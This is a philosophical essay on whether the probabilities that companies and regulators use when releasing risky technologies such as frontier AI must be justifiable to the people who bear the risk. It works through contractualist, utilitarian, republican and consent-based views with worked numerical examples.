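# Whether deployment risk probabilities should be justifiable to those who bear the risk

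## What is a deployment risk probability, and where does choice enter it?

A deployment risk probability is the probability of a stated harm, over a stated period, that someone relies on when deciding to put a technology into use. An airline regulator relies on one when it lets a new aircraft carry passengers, and a nuclear plant operator does when it starts up a reactor. If a technology has a long record, accident statistics largely determine the number. A new technology has no such record, so the number depends partly on somebody's choices about which harm to count, how many years to look ahead, which past events to compare the technology with, and whose opinion to trust. The people who would suffer if the harm occurred (the risk bearers, whether or not they use the technology) usually have no part in those choices. Whether somebody must nevertheless be able to justify the choices to them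 is a question in moral and political philosophy, and a practical one for companies that release powerful AI systems and the governments that oversee them.

### Estimate, limit and procedure

A risk bearer who objects to a release may be objecting to the deployment risk probability, to the acceptable-risk limit, or to the procedure behind both. The limit is the highest probability of the harm at which the technology may still go into use. The procedure covers who estimated the probability, who set the limit, in what order, and with what checks.

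*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how established safety standards separate setting risk criteria from analysing the risk. An organisation fixes its criteria at the planning stage, analyses the risk, compares the result with the criteria, and records its reasons if it goes ahead. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturer, sets the limit for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. Most developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. Their release decisions still depend on a judgement that serious harm is unlikely enough, but they often don't express that judgement as a number.

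Two companies can agree on the probability of a catastrophe and still disagree about whether to release a technology. If both estimate 1%, but one has a limit of 2% and the other a limit of 0.1%, only the first will release, even if they agree on every fact about the technology. The limit is a judgement about what risks people may impose on one another, and any particular figure can look arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises this worry about a rule that permits an act only if its probability of killing an innocent person is below 0.1%, because it is hard to find a principled reason to choose that figure over 0.2% or 0.01%.

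The procedure matters separately because the limit can distort the estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that when a threshold determines whether a product can be released, the company has an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Such a company's number might be right, but an outsider would have little reason to believe it.

### A release and its break-even point

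A simple invented case shows how much can hang on the estimate. A company is deciding whether to release a new system to a whole population. If all goes well, each person gets a benefit worth 1 unit. If a catastrophe occurs, each person loses 50 units and gets no benefit. Write p for the probability of catastrophe. The orthodox way to weigh such prospects is expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

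expected gain per person = (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−50) = 1 − 51p

The expected gain is zero when p is 1/51, or about 1.96%. The release is a good bet for each person below that break-even probability and a bad one above it. The expected gain is 0.95 units at 0.1%, 0.49 at 1%, and −1.55 at 5%. Everyone in this example agrees on the size of the benefit and the severity of the catastrophe, so if the company's engineers believe p is 1% and its critics believe it is 5%, whether to release depends on which estimate they accept.

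The break-even point depends on the stakes. If each person lost 500 units in the catastrophe, it would be 1/501, or about 0.2%. It is only one possible limit on acceptable risk, and a cautious regulator could set a much lower one. But unlike a limit of 0.1% given without explanation, it has a reason behind it, at least for someone who accepts that expected gain is the right thing to consider.

### Chance, credence and ambiguity

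The probability p could be any of several kinds of thing, and what a critic may reasonably ask about it depends on which.

Chance is a kind of probability that depends on the world and not on what anyone knows. A fair die with a star on one of its six faces has a one-in-six chance of landing star up, whatever anyone believes.

A credence is a degree of belief, and it depends on the believer's evidence. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor has two drugs and knows that one will cure her patient and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Her credence that the first drug is the lethal one should be one half. That number reflects her evidence, not a property of the drug, and someone with better evidence could have a credence close to zero or one. A credence can also fail to match the evidence its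 holder already has, so critics can fault it before the outcome is known.

Ambiguity means that the evidence supports a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which the player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, depending on the hidden faces. Lohn shows that the player could sensibly give three different figures. The evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, because one face certainly has a star. A star is plausible to degree 4/6, because four faces could have one. A player who wants a single likelihood might answer 1/3, the proportion of stars among the faces already seen.

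For a technology with no track record, p is nearly always a credence, and often an ambiguous one. Lohn thinks the uncertainty about catastrophe from AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. If the evidence on the invented release is consistent with any p from 0.1% to 5%, the expected gain could be anywhere from 0.95 to −1.55, so it isn't even clear whether to expect a gain or a loss. Decision theorists have rival rules for such cases.

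### Where the choices lie

The probability of "an AI disaster" depends heavily on how the disaster is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives AI experts' estimates for disasters of different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 1% assuming slow AI progress and 5% assuming rapid progress.

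Those figures also concern AI as a whole, while a company releases one system among many and has to decide how much of the total risk to count as its own. Ziosi and colleagues report that many developers count only marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. Developers disagree on the baseline, which may be an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If each company measures itself against the others, the total risk can rise even though each release looks harmless.

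The period can change the answer just as much. Assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. In the invented case, the 2030 figure would favour release and the other two would count against it. Small annual risks also add up. A steady 0.1% a year comes to about 1.98% over twenty years, just past the break-even point. A fair comparison has to count benefits and harms over the same period. If a company compares decades of benefit with one year of risk, that choice biases the result towards release before anyone looks at the evidence.

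The estimator also chooses a reference class, the set of past events from which to work out a frequency. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss this choice in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A car insurer can use drivers in the same city, and choosing different data might shift the estimate by about 20%. For human extinction through AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the central uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. One could instead extrapolate from the deaths AI has caused so far. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, expects this would give a very low figure, but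 one for today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

People with the same evidence still start from different prior probabilities, the credences they hold before they weigh that evidence. In the half-seen die example, a player who answers 1/3 assumes that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Another player, who starts out treating each hidden face as equally likely to be starred or blank, gets 5/12, about 42%, from the same three visible faces.

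Priors of this sort seem to explain a good deal of the disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of joint work by 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (roughly, extinction or the collapse of civilisation) went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. They disagreed about how long AI would take to get far beyond humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult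 even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. These disagreements were often connected to broader differences in worldview. The sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

Yet the same people nearly agreed on a different question. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, which included large falls in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Their final estimates for the narrower harm and the nearer date differed by a factor of more than 160. So part of the apparent dispute about how dangerous AI is depends on which question the organisers asked.

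An estimator can also build a model that breaks the catastrophe into steps and combines their probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works for asteroids, because modellers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones. For AI, the probabilities of the steps are themselves guesses, and the result depends heavily on how the modeller treats uncertainty about them. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that averages mislead when that uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and reaches a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The organisers of the essay contest that Bates entered were considering a range of 7% to 35%. In the invented case, the release would be permitted at 1.6% but ruled out at any figure in the organisers' range.

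The choice of summary alone can produce gaps of this size. A modeller who thinks p is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% could report the ordinary average, which is 5.05%, or the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to each order of magnitude and is 1%. Under expected utility theory, the ordinary average is the right figure to put into 1 − 51p, because the gain falls in a straight line as p rises. But a modeller who reports 1% has made no arithmetical mistake, and a reader who sees only the final number could not tell which summary was used.

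The last big choice is whose judgement to use. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, which Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability of extinction through AI by 2100. The median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) gave 0.38%. These figures do not apply directly to the invented catastrophe, which is less severe than extinction, but they show that two respectable panels could give estimates on opposite sides of a break-even point like 1.96%.

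A forecaster's past accuracy on ordinary questions is very weak evidence of their skill with rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never reports less than 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, showing reliably that the other is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. Forecasters' judgements can also be pooled, but someone then has to choose the panel and the pooling rule.

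Even so, some probabilities are better supported than others. The player who has seen a star on the die cannot reasonably put its probability at zero, and more evidence would narrow the range further. Lohn contrasts AI catastrophe with cyber intrusions, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. For a technology without a record, the range of probabilities that are reasonable given the evidence is often wide enough to include some that would make deployment a good bet and others that would make it a bad one.

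### Two standards of justification

Contractualism, here mainly the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject every set of principles that permits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* entry explains that because each person objects only on their own behalf, several lesser complaints cannot together outweigh one person's weightier one.

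Public justification is a requirement on political power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* entry, a coercive law meets this requirement only if each member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it. The reasons may differ from person to person, and they are the ones people would recognise if they were better informed and thought more clearly, whether or not they accept them now.

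Narayanan and Kapoor apply the requirement of public justification directly to probabilities. In their view, a policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability should be able to explain it to the public, especially when the policy imposes large and uneven burdens. They do not object to companies using such forecasts for their own private decisions. A company's decision to release a risky system to millions of people fits neither case well, because the decision is private but most of the people exposed to the risk have no say in it.

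## Why might people at risk be owed a justification of the probability?

Scanlon's contractualism applies to how anyone treats anyone else, so it covers a private company's release of a risky system as well as a government's decision to allow it. If Scanlon is right, the company must be able to justify the release to each person exposed to the risk. A further argument is needed to show that the company must also justify the probability it relied on.

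### The test of reasonable rejection

In Scanlon's test, people accept or reject principles rather than single acts. A principle is a general claim that certain considerations are good enough reasons to act in a certain way under certain conditions. One example is that a company may release a system when it believes the probability of catastrophe is below 1%.

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives two main reasons for looking at principles. The first is that effects that are trivial in a single case can add up to a serious burden on one person over many cases. The second is that people have reason to want security, meaning justified confidence that others will not treat them in certain ways. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant wants it not to explode, and also wants good grounds to believe the operator is careful.

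One tests a principle by considering what people in each position under it, such as user, worker or bystander, generally have reason to want. Scanlon calls these their generic reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city that must remove hazardous waste and warns residents to stay indoors. One resident, Curious, goes to look because of the warnings and damages her lungs. The warnings made her worse off, but she can't reject a policy of warning people on that ground, because people generally have reason to want control over their exposure to danger.

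The reasons must also be personal, meaning that they concern how living under the principle would affect the person who objects. They need not concern well-being, so a person can object to a rule that assigns burdens by race even if a lottery would have left them with the same burden. Whether an objection is reasonable also depends on what others stand to lose. It is normally unreasonable if every alternative would burden somebody else more.

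In its original form, the test compared one person's complaint with one other person's, never with the sum of many people's complaints. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's best-known illustration, the Transmitter Room. After an accident in a television transmitter room, Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt the signal for about fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching a World Cup match. Each viewer can complain only of missing those minutes of football, which is far less serious than Jones's pain, so the station must interrupt the broadcast. If complaints were added together, a large enough audience would outweigh Jones.

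Scanlon no longer defends the ban in this strict form. He now thinks it was a mistake to compare a complaint with only the strongest one on the other side, because that ignores some people's reasons. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger or five. The one stranger's reason to want rescue balances that of one of the five, but the other four's reasons remain, so the one cannot reasonably reject a principle that favours the five. Scanlon still thinks the station should help Jones, but for a different reason. He argues that even if viewers have paid for an uninterrupted match, the station's obligation to them lapses when keeping it would mean leaving a man in such pain, so there are no viewers' claims to add up. The same obligation does count when the station schedules routine maintenance.

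Under the part of the ban that survives, a person can reject a principle only on grounds of their own, so millions of people exposed to the same slight risk cannot merge their complaints into one large one. The reasons on the other side can be added together if they are relevant to the decision, though Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance. This makes the probability of harm more important, because a low probability is one of the things that might make a complaint slight, and many small benefits may together outweigh a slight complaint even if they count for nothing against a grave one.

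### From complaints to probabilities

In the invented release, each user gains 1 unit if all goes well, and everyone loses 50 units in a catastrophe, which has probability p. Ana will use the system and Ben will not, so Ben has only the risk. If a person's expected loss measures the strength of their complaint, Ben's complaint against the release is 50p, and Ana's complaint against a ban is the expected gain she would miss, 1 − 51p.

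If p is 0.5%, Ben's complaint is 0.25 and Ana's is 0.745, so hers is stronger. If p is 1.5%, Ben's is 0.75 and Ana's is 0.235, so his is stronger. The two complaints are equal when p is 1/101, or about 0.99%, well below the 1.96% at which the release stops being a good bet for Ana. If the evidence is consistent with both 0.5% and 1.5%, whoever chooses between them also chooses whose complaint prevails.

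That suggests an argument with four premises:

1. A company may release the system only if it can justify doing so to each person exposed.
2. A low probability of harm weakens a person's complaint about exposure to it.
3. The evidence leaves several probabilities open, and the company chooses among them.
4. A consideration can weaken a person's complaint only if someone could defend it to that person.

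The company must therefore rely on a probability that someone could defend to the person bearing the risk, because an indefensible number would not answer Ben's complaint.

The duty to justify the release to each person is the core of contractualism. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) writes that he is still struggling with how much moral content is already present in judgements about whether a reason for rejection is sufficient. If Ben's objection succeeds only because we already think it wrong to expose him, the contractualist test explains little about why it is wrong. But the argument about probabilities needs only the claim that the company owes Ben a justification that takes his reasons seriously, not a complete theory of wrongness. Many people who are not contractualists would accept that claim.

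Contractualists disagree about whether improbability weakens a complaint. In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) thinks contractualism is well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may impose on them directly, though he finds "directly" hard to define. One principle he considers gives ethical weight to the aims an act could be consistent with, whatever the agent actually intends. Two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm show why this might help. Many people would let ambulances speed if that saved five patients for each pedestrian killed. They would still let a driver brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay would kill five patients inside. A driver who speeds can still be trying to hit nobody, but a driver who refuses to brake cannot. By the same reasoning, a company that picks a flattering risk estimate to avoid delay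 will find it hard to show that its conduct is consistent with trying to harm nobody.

Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that basing the strength of Ben's complaint on the harm alone, however unlikely, would rule out almost every useful activity, since nearly all of them will gravely harm somebody. Anyone who wants to permit driving or air travel therefore has to let probability matter somewhere.

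The company can choose a probability only where the evidence leaves room, as it usually does for a new technology. Even then, it chooses only an estimate, and the real strength of Ben's complaint seems to depend on the facts. But the company still has to decide how much weight to give his complaint, and Ben has to live with the result. A contractualist can therefore apply Scanlon's test to the way companies choose their estimates. Ben has a strong reason to reject a principle that lets a company use whichever plausible estimate best suits its plans, because that principle gives him no security. Ana would lose little if the company had to have proper grounds for its figure. This form of the argument is better because it doesn't assume that picking a number changes how strong Ben's complaint really is.

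The last premise, that only a defensible consideration can weaken a complaint, holds even when an unsupported guess turns out to be right. Suppose the company guesses 0.5% and later research happens to support it. Ben can still complain, even though he was never in much danger. Scanlon ties reasonable belief to the information available to the believer, and the company had no information that supported 0.5%. Ben can reject a principle that lets companies guess, because most guesses will be less accurate.

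He can't reject a figure merely because he dislikes it. If the available evidence clearly supports 0.5%, refusing to believe it is unreasonable. Ana can also demand reasons if a regulator uses 1.5% to keep the system from her. The argument therefore doesn't automatically favour the more cautious number, and it doesn't settle which to use when the reasons for both are equally good.

### Justifiable to Ben, or justified to him?

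The company could meet this standard without speaking to Ben. Scanlon somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests an agreement, when his view depends on the reasons people have. Steuwer makes a similar point with the example of a policy that will kill the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that is, but the president can still address a justification to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition". In Steuwer's view, contractualism concerns whether an act is justifiable, which includes taking account of complaints that nobody raises.

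A probability is justifiable to Ben, then, if there are adequate reasons for relying on it, given the evidence and what he stands to lose. Justifying it to him also requires giving him those reasons in a form he can understand well enough to accept or dispute them.

The difference matters most when an expert relies on evidence that lay people cannot assess. Suppose an engineer bases her 0.5% on simulations that only specialists understand. Her figure is justifiable only if a competent person who shared Ben's interests would accept that her evidence supports it. She can't adopt a favourable assumption because it suits her employer, but Ben's difficulty with the mathematics doesn't count against her estimate. To justify the figure to him, she would have to offer something he can judge, such as what result would have changed her mind, whether specialists with no stake in the release reached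 a similar figure, and how earlier estimates by the same method turned out.

If the probability only had to be justifiable, the engineer could consult an imaginary, perfectly informed Ben and ignore the real one. Besch (2017), in *On justification, idealization, and discursive purchase*, says that the more a standard of justification idealises people, the less influence actual people have over what passes. Besch proposes limiting this idealisation so that actual people have a genuine option of rejecting a proposal in a way that counts. For a technical estimate, that plausibly means that Ben, or a specialist he has reason to trust, can see the basis of the figure and challenge it.

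A contractualist argument also supports disclosure. In a variant of the hazardous waste case, the officials could remove the waste secretly, and fewer people would suffer lung damage than if they issued warnings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractualists still favour the warnings, partly because everyone has reason to object when officials hide important information from people they consider unable to handle it. The same objection applies to a company that conceals its risk estimate because the public might misread it.

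The philosopher Rainer Forst bases morality and politics on a right to justification. As Besch summarises Forst's requirement, a moral or political claim is valid only if it is equally acceptable to everyone affected. Forst calls the two parts of this requirement reciprocity and generality. The requirement applies more naturally to the claim that a 0.5% probability entitles the company to go ahead, or a state to license the release, than to the figure itself. Ben is affected, so the company can't justify that claim only to its customers. Reciprocity would plausibly also rule out double standards, such as a company dismissing a rival's 0.5% as unproven for lack of a long safety record while expecting Ben to accept its own 0.5% on its engineers' word.

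### Power over the number

Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that one person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere in their life, even without using it. A slave with a kindly master is still unfree. If a company alone chooses the estimate, the acceptable-risk limit and the release date, Ben is in a similar position with respect to this risk. He depends on the company's goodwill, even if its estimate is excellent. Better reasons for the estimate would not change that, but a regulator or court with the power to stop the release would. Concern about domination is therefore a more direct argument than Scanlon's test for making the company actually answerable.

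An argument from domination has to avoid condemning every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, but few people would call that domination. Drivers have to obey traffic law, and most of them are also pedestrians. The charge of domination is more plausible where the power to impose risk is one-sided and unchecked.

Related Kantian views hold that risky conduct is wrong because it fails to respect people as inviolable or as equals. Fried suspects that their defenders cannot say what respect requires without falling back on a qualified duty not to harm, which would bring back the old problems about trading one person's risk against another's benefit. Someone who worries about domination can reply by comparing two companies whose releases give Ben the same probability of harm. One answers to an independent safety board and the other to nobody, so only the second can ignore every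 objection he makes. That seems to give him an extra complaint, though it is hard to say how much additional risk would be worth accepting to remove it.

### Is an accurate probability enough?

Utilitarians judge an act by its expected total benefit. On their view, Ben needs a good estimate, but nobody owes him a justification of it for its own sake. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, treats probabilities as degrees of belief that others can check for consistency and against events. One check is calibration, which means that about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives 70% should happen. Another is the Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome, where zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives 70% to rain, 10% to snow and 20% to clear skies scores 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.14 if it rains.

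This view raises a serious objection to contractualism. If a company uses an estimate that is easier to defend instead of a more accurate one, and makes a worse decision as a result, some people suffer a loss that no gain to others offsets. Baron makes the same objection to any moral theory that recommends less than the best option.

But scores are little help with rare disasters, as an example from Narayanan and Kapoor shows. If one forecaster gives 0.5%, another gives 5%, and no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores are 0.00005 and 0.005. Both scores are nearly perfect, although in Ana's case the first forecast favours release and the second counts against it. Baron argues that the Brier score measures a forecast's usefulness, but the argument assumes that the threshold for action is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and for catastrophes it lies close to zero.

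People can then judge such an estimate only by the evidence and reasoning behind it. Baron's own account tends to support this, because he suggests that the "true probability" of an event is the one the best possible judge would give on the available evidence. Ben could hardly reject that figure reasonably, so a utilitarian and a contractualist will often want the company to use the same number. The contractualist need not insist on an explicit argument, because a forecaster who can't explain her method can instead offer Ben her long record of success with similar events.

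A utilitarian may want companies to publish the reasoning behind their risk estimates because outsiders catch mistakes, but would drop the demand if secrecy produced better decisions. Scanlon, by contrast, argues that people have reason to want to live with others on terms that each can justify to the rest. Telling someone at risk that the total benefit is larger doesn't by itself give them such a justification.

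### Is justification a substitute for consent?

A consent theorist will object that Ben never agreed to the risk. A surgeon with excellent evidence that an operation is safe still may not operate on a competent patient who refuses. It is not obvious why good reasons for a probability should let a company impose a risk on millions of people without their consent. Hypothetical agreement won't satisfy this critic. Fried distinguishes versions of contractualism that rely on unanimous hypothetical consent from Scanlon's, which relies on reasons, but neither kind requires Ben's actual consent.

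Contractualists reply by explaining why consent matters when it does. Scanlon argues that promises must be voluntary because of the value of having a choice, not because consent has an independent moral power. The same explanation fits surgery, since patients have strong reason to want control over their own bodies and respecting a refusal usually places little burden on other people. Requiring everyone's consent to a release would be different, because it would give each person a veto over what happens to everyone else. In the hazardous waste case, a single resident could keep the waste next to all the other residents' homes, and those neighbours could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this.

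The reply is strongest when doing nothing is also dangerous, as in that case. It is weaker for an optional product, where Ben can fairly ask why he should bear a risk for Ana's convenience. If the company could let him opt out of the risk at modest cost, the value of choice is a reason to do so even when its estimate is sound. The estimate still matters if Ben consents. If he agrees because the company tells him the risk is 0.5%, and the company has no good grounds for that figure, it can't use his agreement as a defence.

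## Does a person's objection weaken when the harm is unlikely, and by whose probability?

Ben's complaint against the invented release came to 50p because the calculation multiplied his possible loss by its probability. Contractualists have disagreed since the late 1990s about whether this is fair. Ex ante contractualists accept it because they measure complaints by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a 1% risk of death gives Ben about a hundredth of the complaint that certain death would. Ex post contractualists measure complaints by the harms people suffer in the possible outcomes. They think that if a policy is going to kill somebody, that person can object to the full harm of death, however small everyone's risk was beforehand.

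Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), presents the choice as a dilemma. Ex post objections make it hard to justify the risks of most public policy, the problem Fried raised about ordinary useful activities. But a fully ex ante contractualism may recommend much the same things as cost-benefit analysis, to which it was supposed to be an alternative.

### One million children

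In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with a case called Mass Vaccination. A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces a vaccine, and it can make only one. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanently paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection and dying. The children's risks are independent, so about 1,000 will probably die. The probability that none will die is 0.999 to the power of a million, which is effectively zero.

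An ex post contractualist compares the worst complaint under each vaccine and chooses Vaccine 1, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. Frick thinks this is wrong, and argues from the case of a single child. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates his argument with numbers. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2.

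The same reasoning applies to each of the other 999,999 children. Whatever happens, the government can tell each family that it did what was best for their child on the information it had, which it couldn't say if it chose Vaccine 1. This argument rests on the ex ante Pareto principle, under which we should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any alternative would.

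On the same numbers, Vaccine 2 would remain the better bet for Ann until its failure rate reached 20%, so the principle would favour a vaccine under which about 190,000 children would die over one under which none would. Valuing life with a paralysed leg at 9.9 would lower the limit, but only to a little under 10,000 deaths. People who readily accept 1,000 deaths in the original case may find these figures harder to accept, though the argument about Ann is the same.

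Frick thinks that the distribution of risk matters as well as the expected number of deaths. Vaccine 3 would protect 999,000 children completely and is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors have already identified from their genes. The death toll is about the same as for Vaccine 2. But those 1,000 children each face certain death, so their complaints keep their full strength, and Frick would choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3. Ex post contractualists would probably see Vaccines 2 and 3 as equivalent.

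Scanlon originally held the ex post view, partly because the ex ante view seemed to permit objectionable lotteries. For example, a rule that picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo painful medical experiments might improve everybody's prospects, because medicine would advance and each person's risk of selection would be tiny. Frick responds with a decomposition test. When a principle authorises a series of voluntary acts, each act must be justifiable to everyone at the time someone performs it. When the experimenter is about to start, an identified person faces certain harm, and the low odds before selection cannot justify the experiment to them. Releasing a technology is also a series of acts. If a developer learns after launch that the product is harming a particular group, the low probability it relied on at launch cannot justify keeping the product on sale. Scanlon has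 since moved to the ex ante view, and credits an early version of Frick's paper.

### The case for looking at outcomes

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau defends the ex post view with the Unexploded Mine case, retold in Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can operate the mine detector, but going out in the bad weather will give you pneumonia. The labourer's injury would be ten times as bad as your illness. On the ex ante view, each labourer's complaint is only 10 × 1/100 = 0.1 times as strong as yours, so you may stay in bed. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is plainly wrong, because you know that someone will suffer the injury, and not knowing who makes no moral difference.

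Frick replies by comparing a mass programme with a case in which one child, Clara, is the only patient. If Vaccine 2 is the better bet for Clara and she dies after receiving it, she has no complaint about the choice. It would be odd if a child who died in the mass programme had a stronger complaint just because other children were also at risk. Strengthening her complaint for that reason would seem to add up different people's complaints, which contractualists are supposed to avoid.

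*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) argues for a different way of evaluating outcomes. In its example, Adam and Bill will both go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine leaves each boy with partial sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The other restores one boy's sight completely and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each boy has an equal chance of being the one cured. The risky medicine gives each boy an expected value of (1 + 0.65)/2 = 0.825, which is more than 0.8, so it is better by the ex ante Pareto principle.

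Teresa cares about the boy who ends up worse off. She would choose the equal medicine for Bill's sake if she knew he would be the unlucky one, and for Adam's if she knew it would be him. Since she already knows she would choose it with full information, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think rationality requires her to choose it now. It would be strange to choose something she knows she would reject whichever boy turned out to be unlucky.

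Rüger's Glass Box Villain case shows what the ex ante view can require when a victim's fate is already settled. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate opaque boxes, and nobody knows who is in which. You must choose whether he fires at one box or at the other 25. The one box is made of ordinary glass, so the person inside would die. The other 25 are made of heavy glass that would stop the bullets but leave the occupants permanently disfigured, with lives valued at 9.5 instead of 10. If he shoots at the one, each hostage's expected value is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he shoots at the 25, it is (10 + 25 × 9.5)/26, or about 9.52. The ex ante view therefore requires letting one person die to save 25 from a fairly minor injury.

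On the same view, you should save Zeta if the boxes are transparent and you can see that she is in the weak one. The number of hostages also matters. Saving the person in the weak box improves everyone's prospects if there are fewer than 20 people in the strong boxes and worsens them if there are more, although nobody's injury gets any worse as the number grows. Rüger says that this is just the kind of aggregation contractualists wanted to avoid. I think this is a serious problem for Frick's version, though not for every view on which a low probability weakens a complaint. The person in the weak box is certain to die if the villain shoots at it, and only their identity is uncertain.

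Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by letting people complain at full strength about what actually happens to them and also about the risks they have lived under. Lenman's Russian roulette example shows why the extra complaint is plausible. If Jones fires a revolver at Smith and the chamber is empty, Smith still has something to complain about. In Mass Vaccination, a child who receives Vaccine 1 can complain of a paralysed leg and of a policy that was certain to cause it. A child who dies after Vaccine 2 can complain of death and of having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, the child with the paralysed leg has the stronger total complaint and the government should choose Vaccine 2.

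The problem is how much weight is "enough". Suikkanen points out that the weight can be adjusted to match whatever verdicts seem right, and counts this as a defence against counterexamples. But it also means that no one can use the theory to decide which risks are acceptable until they have settled the weight in some other way. The theory also seems to count the paralysed leg twice, once as a harm and again as a certain risk of that harm. Still, it seems right that exposure to a risk is itself a ground for complaint, which means that even this ex post view needs a probability.

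### Four ways to lose one life

*Risking life and limb* (Otsuka 2015) presents a sequence of cases that distinguishes the views more clearly, and Steuwer extends it. In each case, a comet is about to cause a disaster. The government can prevent the disaster either by a method that will certainly make Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, lose his leg or by one that endangers forty million Californians.

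In Dust, the Californian option releases a dust cloud that will kill exactly one person, who has a rare genetic predisposition, and nobody knows who that is. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel spins over California and releases a ball that kills one person, and nothing true beforehand determines who dies. In Guns, a separate randomising gun points at each Californian, and each gun has an independent 1 in 40 million chance of firing. Steuwer adds Gas, in which a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian, and otherwise harms nobody.

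The expected number of deaths is one in every case. In Guns, the number of people who actually die can vary. Write n for forty million. The probability that every gun stays silent is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is very close to 1/e, or 0.368. The other probabilities follow from it:

exactly one death: n × (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ 0.368

exactly two deaths: [n(n − 1)/2] × (1/n²) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻² ≈ 0.184

The probability of at least one death is therefore 1 − 0.368, or about 63%. Subtracting the probability of exactly one death leaves about 26% for at least two, and subtracting the probability of exactly two leaves about 8% for at least three.

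Reibetanz Moreau would have an ex post contractualist leave a complaint undiscounted only if it is certain that someone will suffer the harm. Steuwer objects that this makes too much depend on remote possibilities. If there were a minute chance that the roulette ball in Wheel would miss everyone, it would no longer be certain that someone dies, and a forbidden risk would become permissible.

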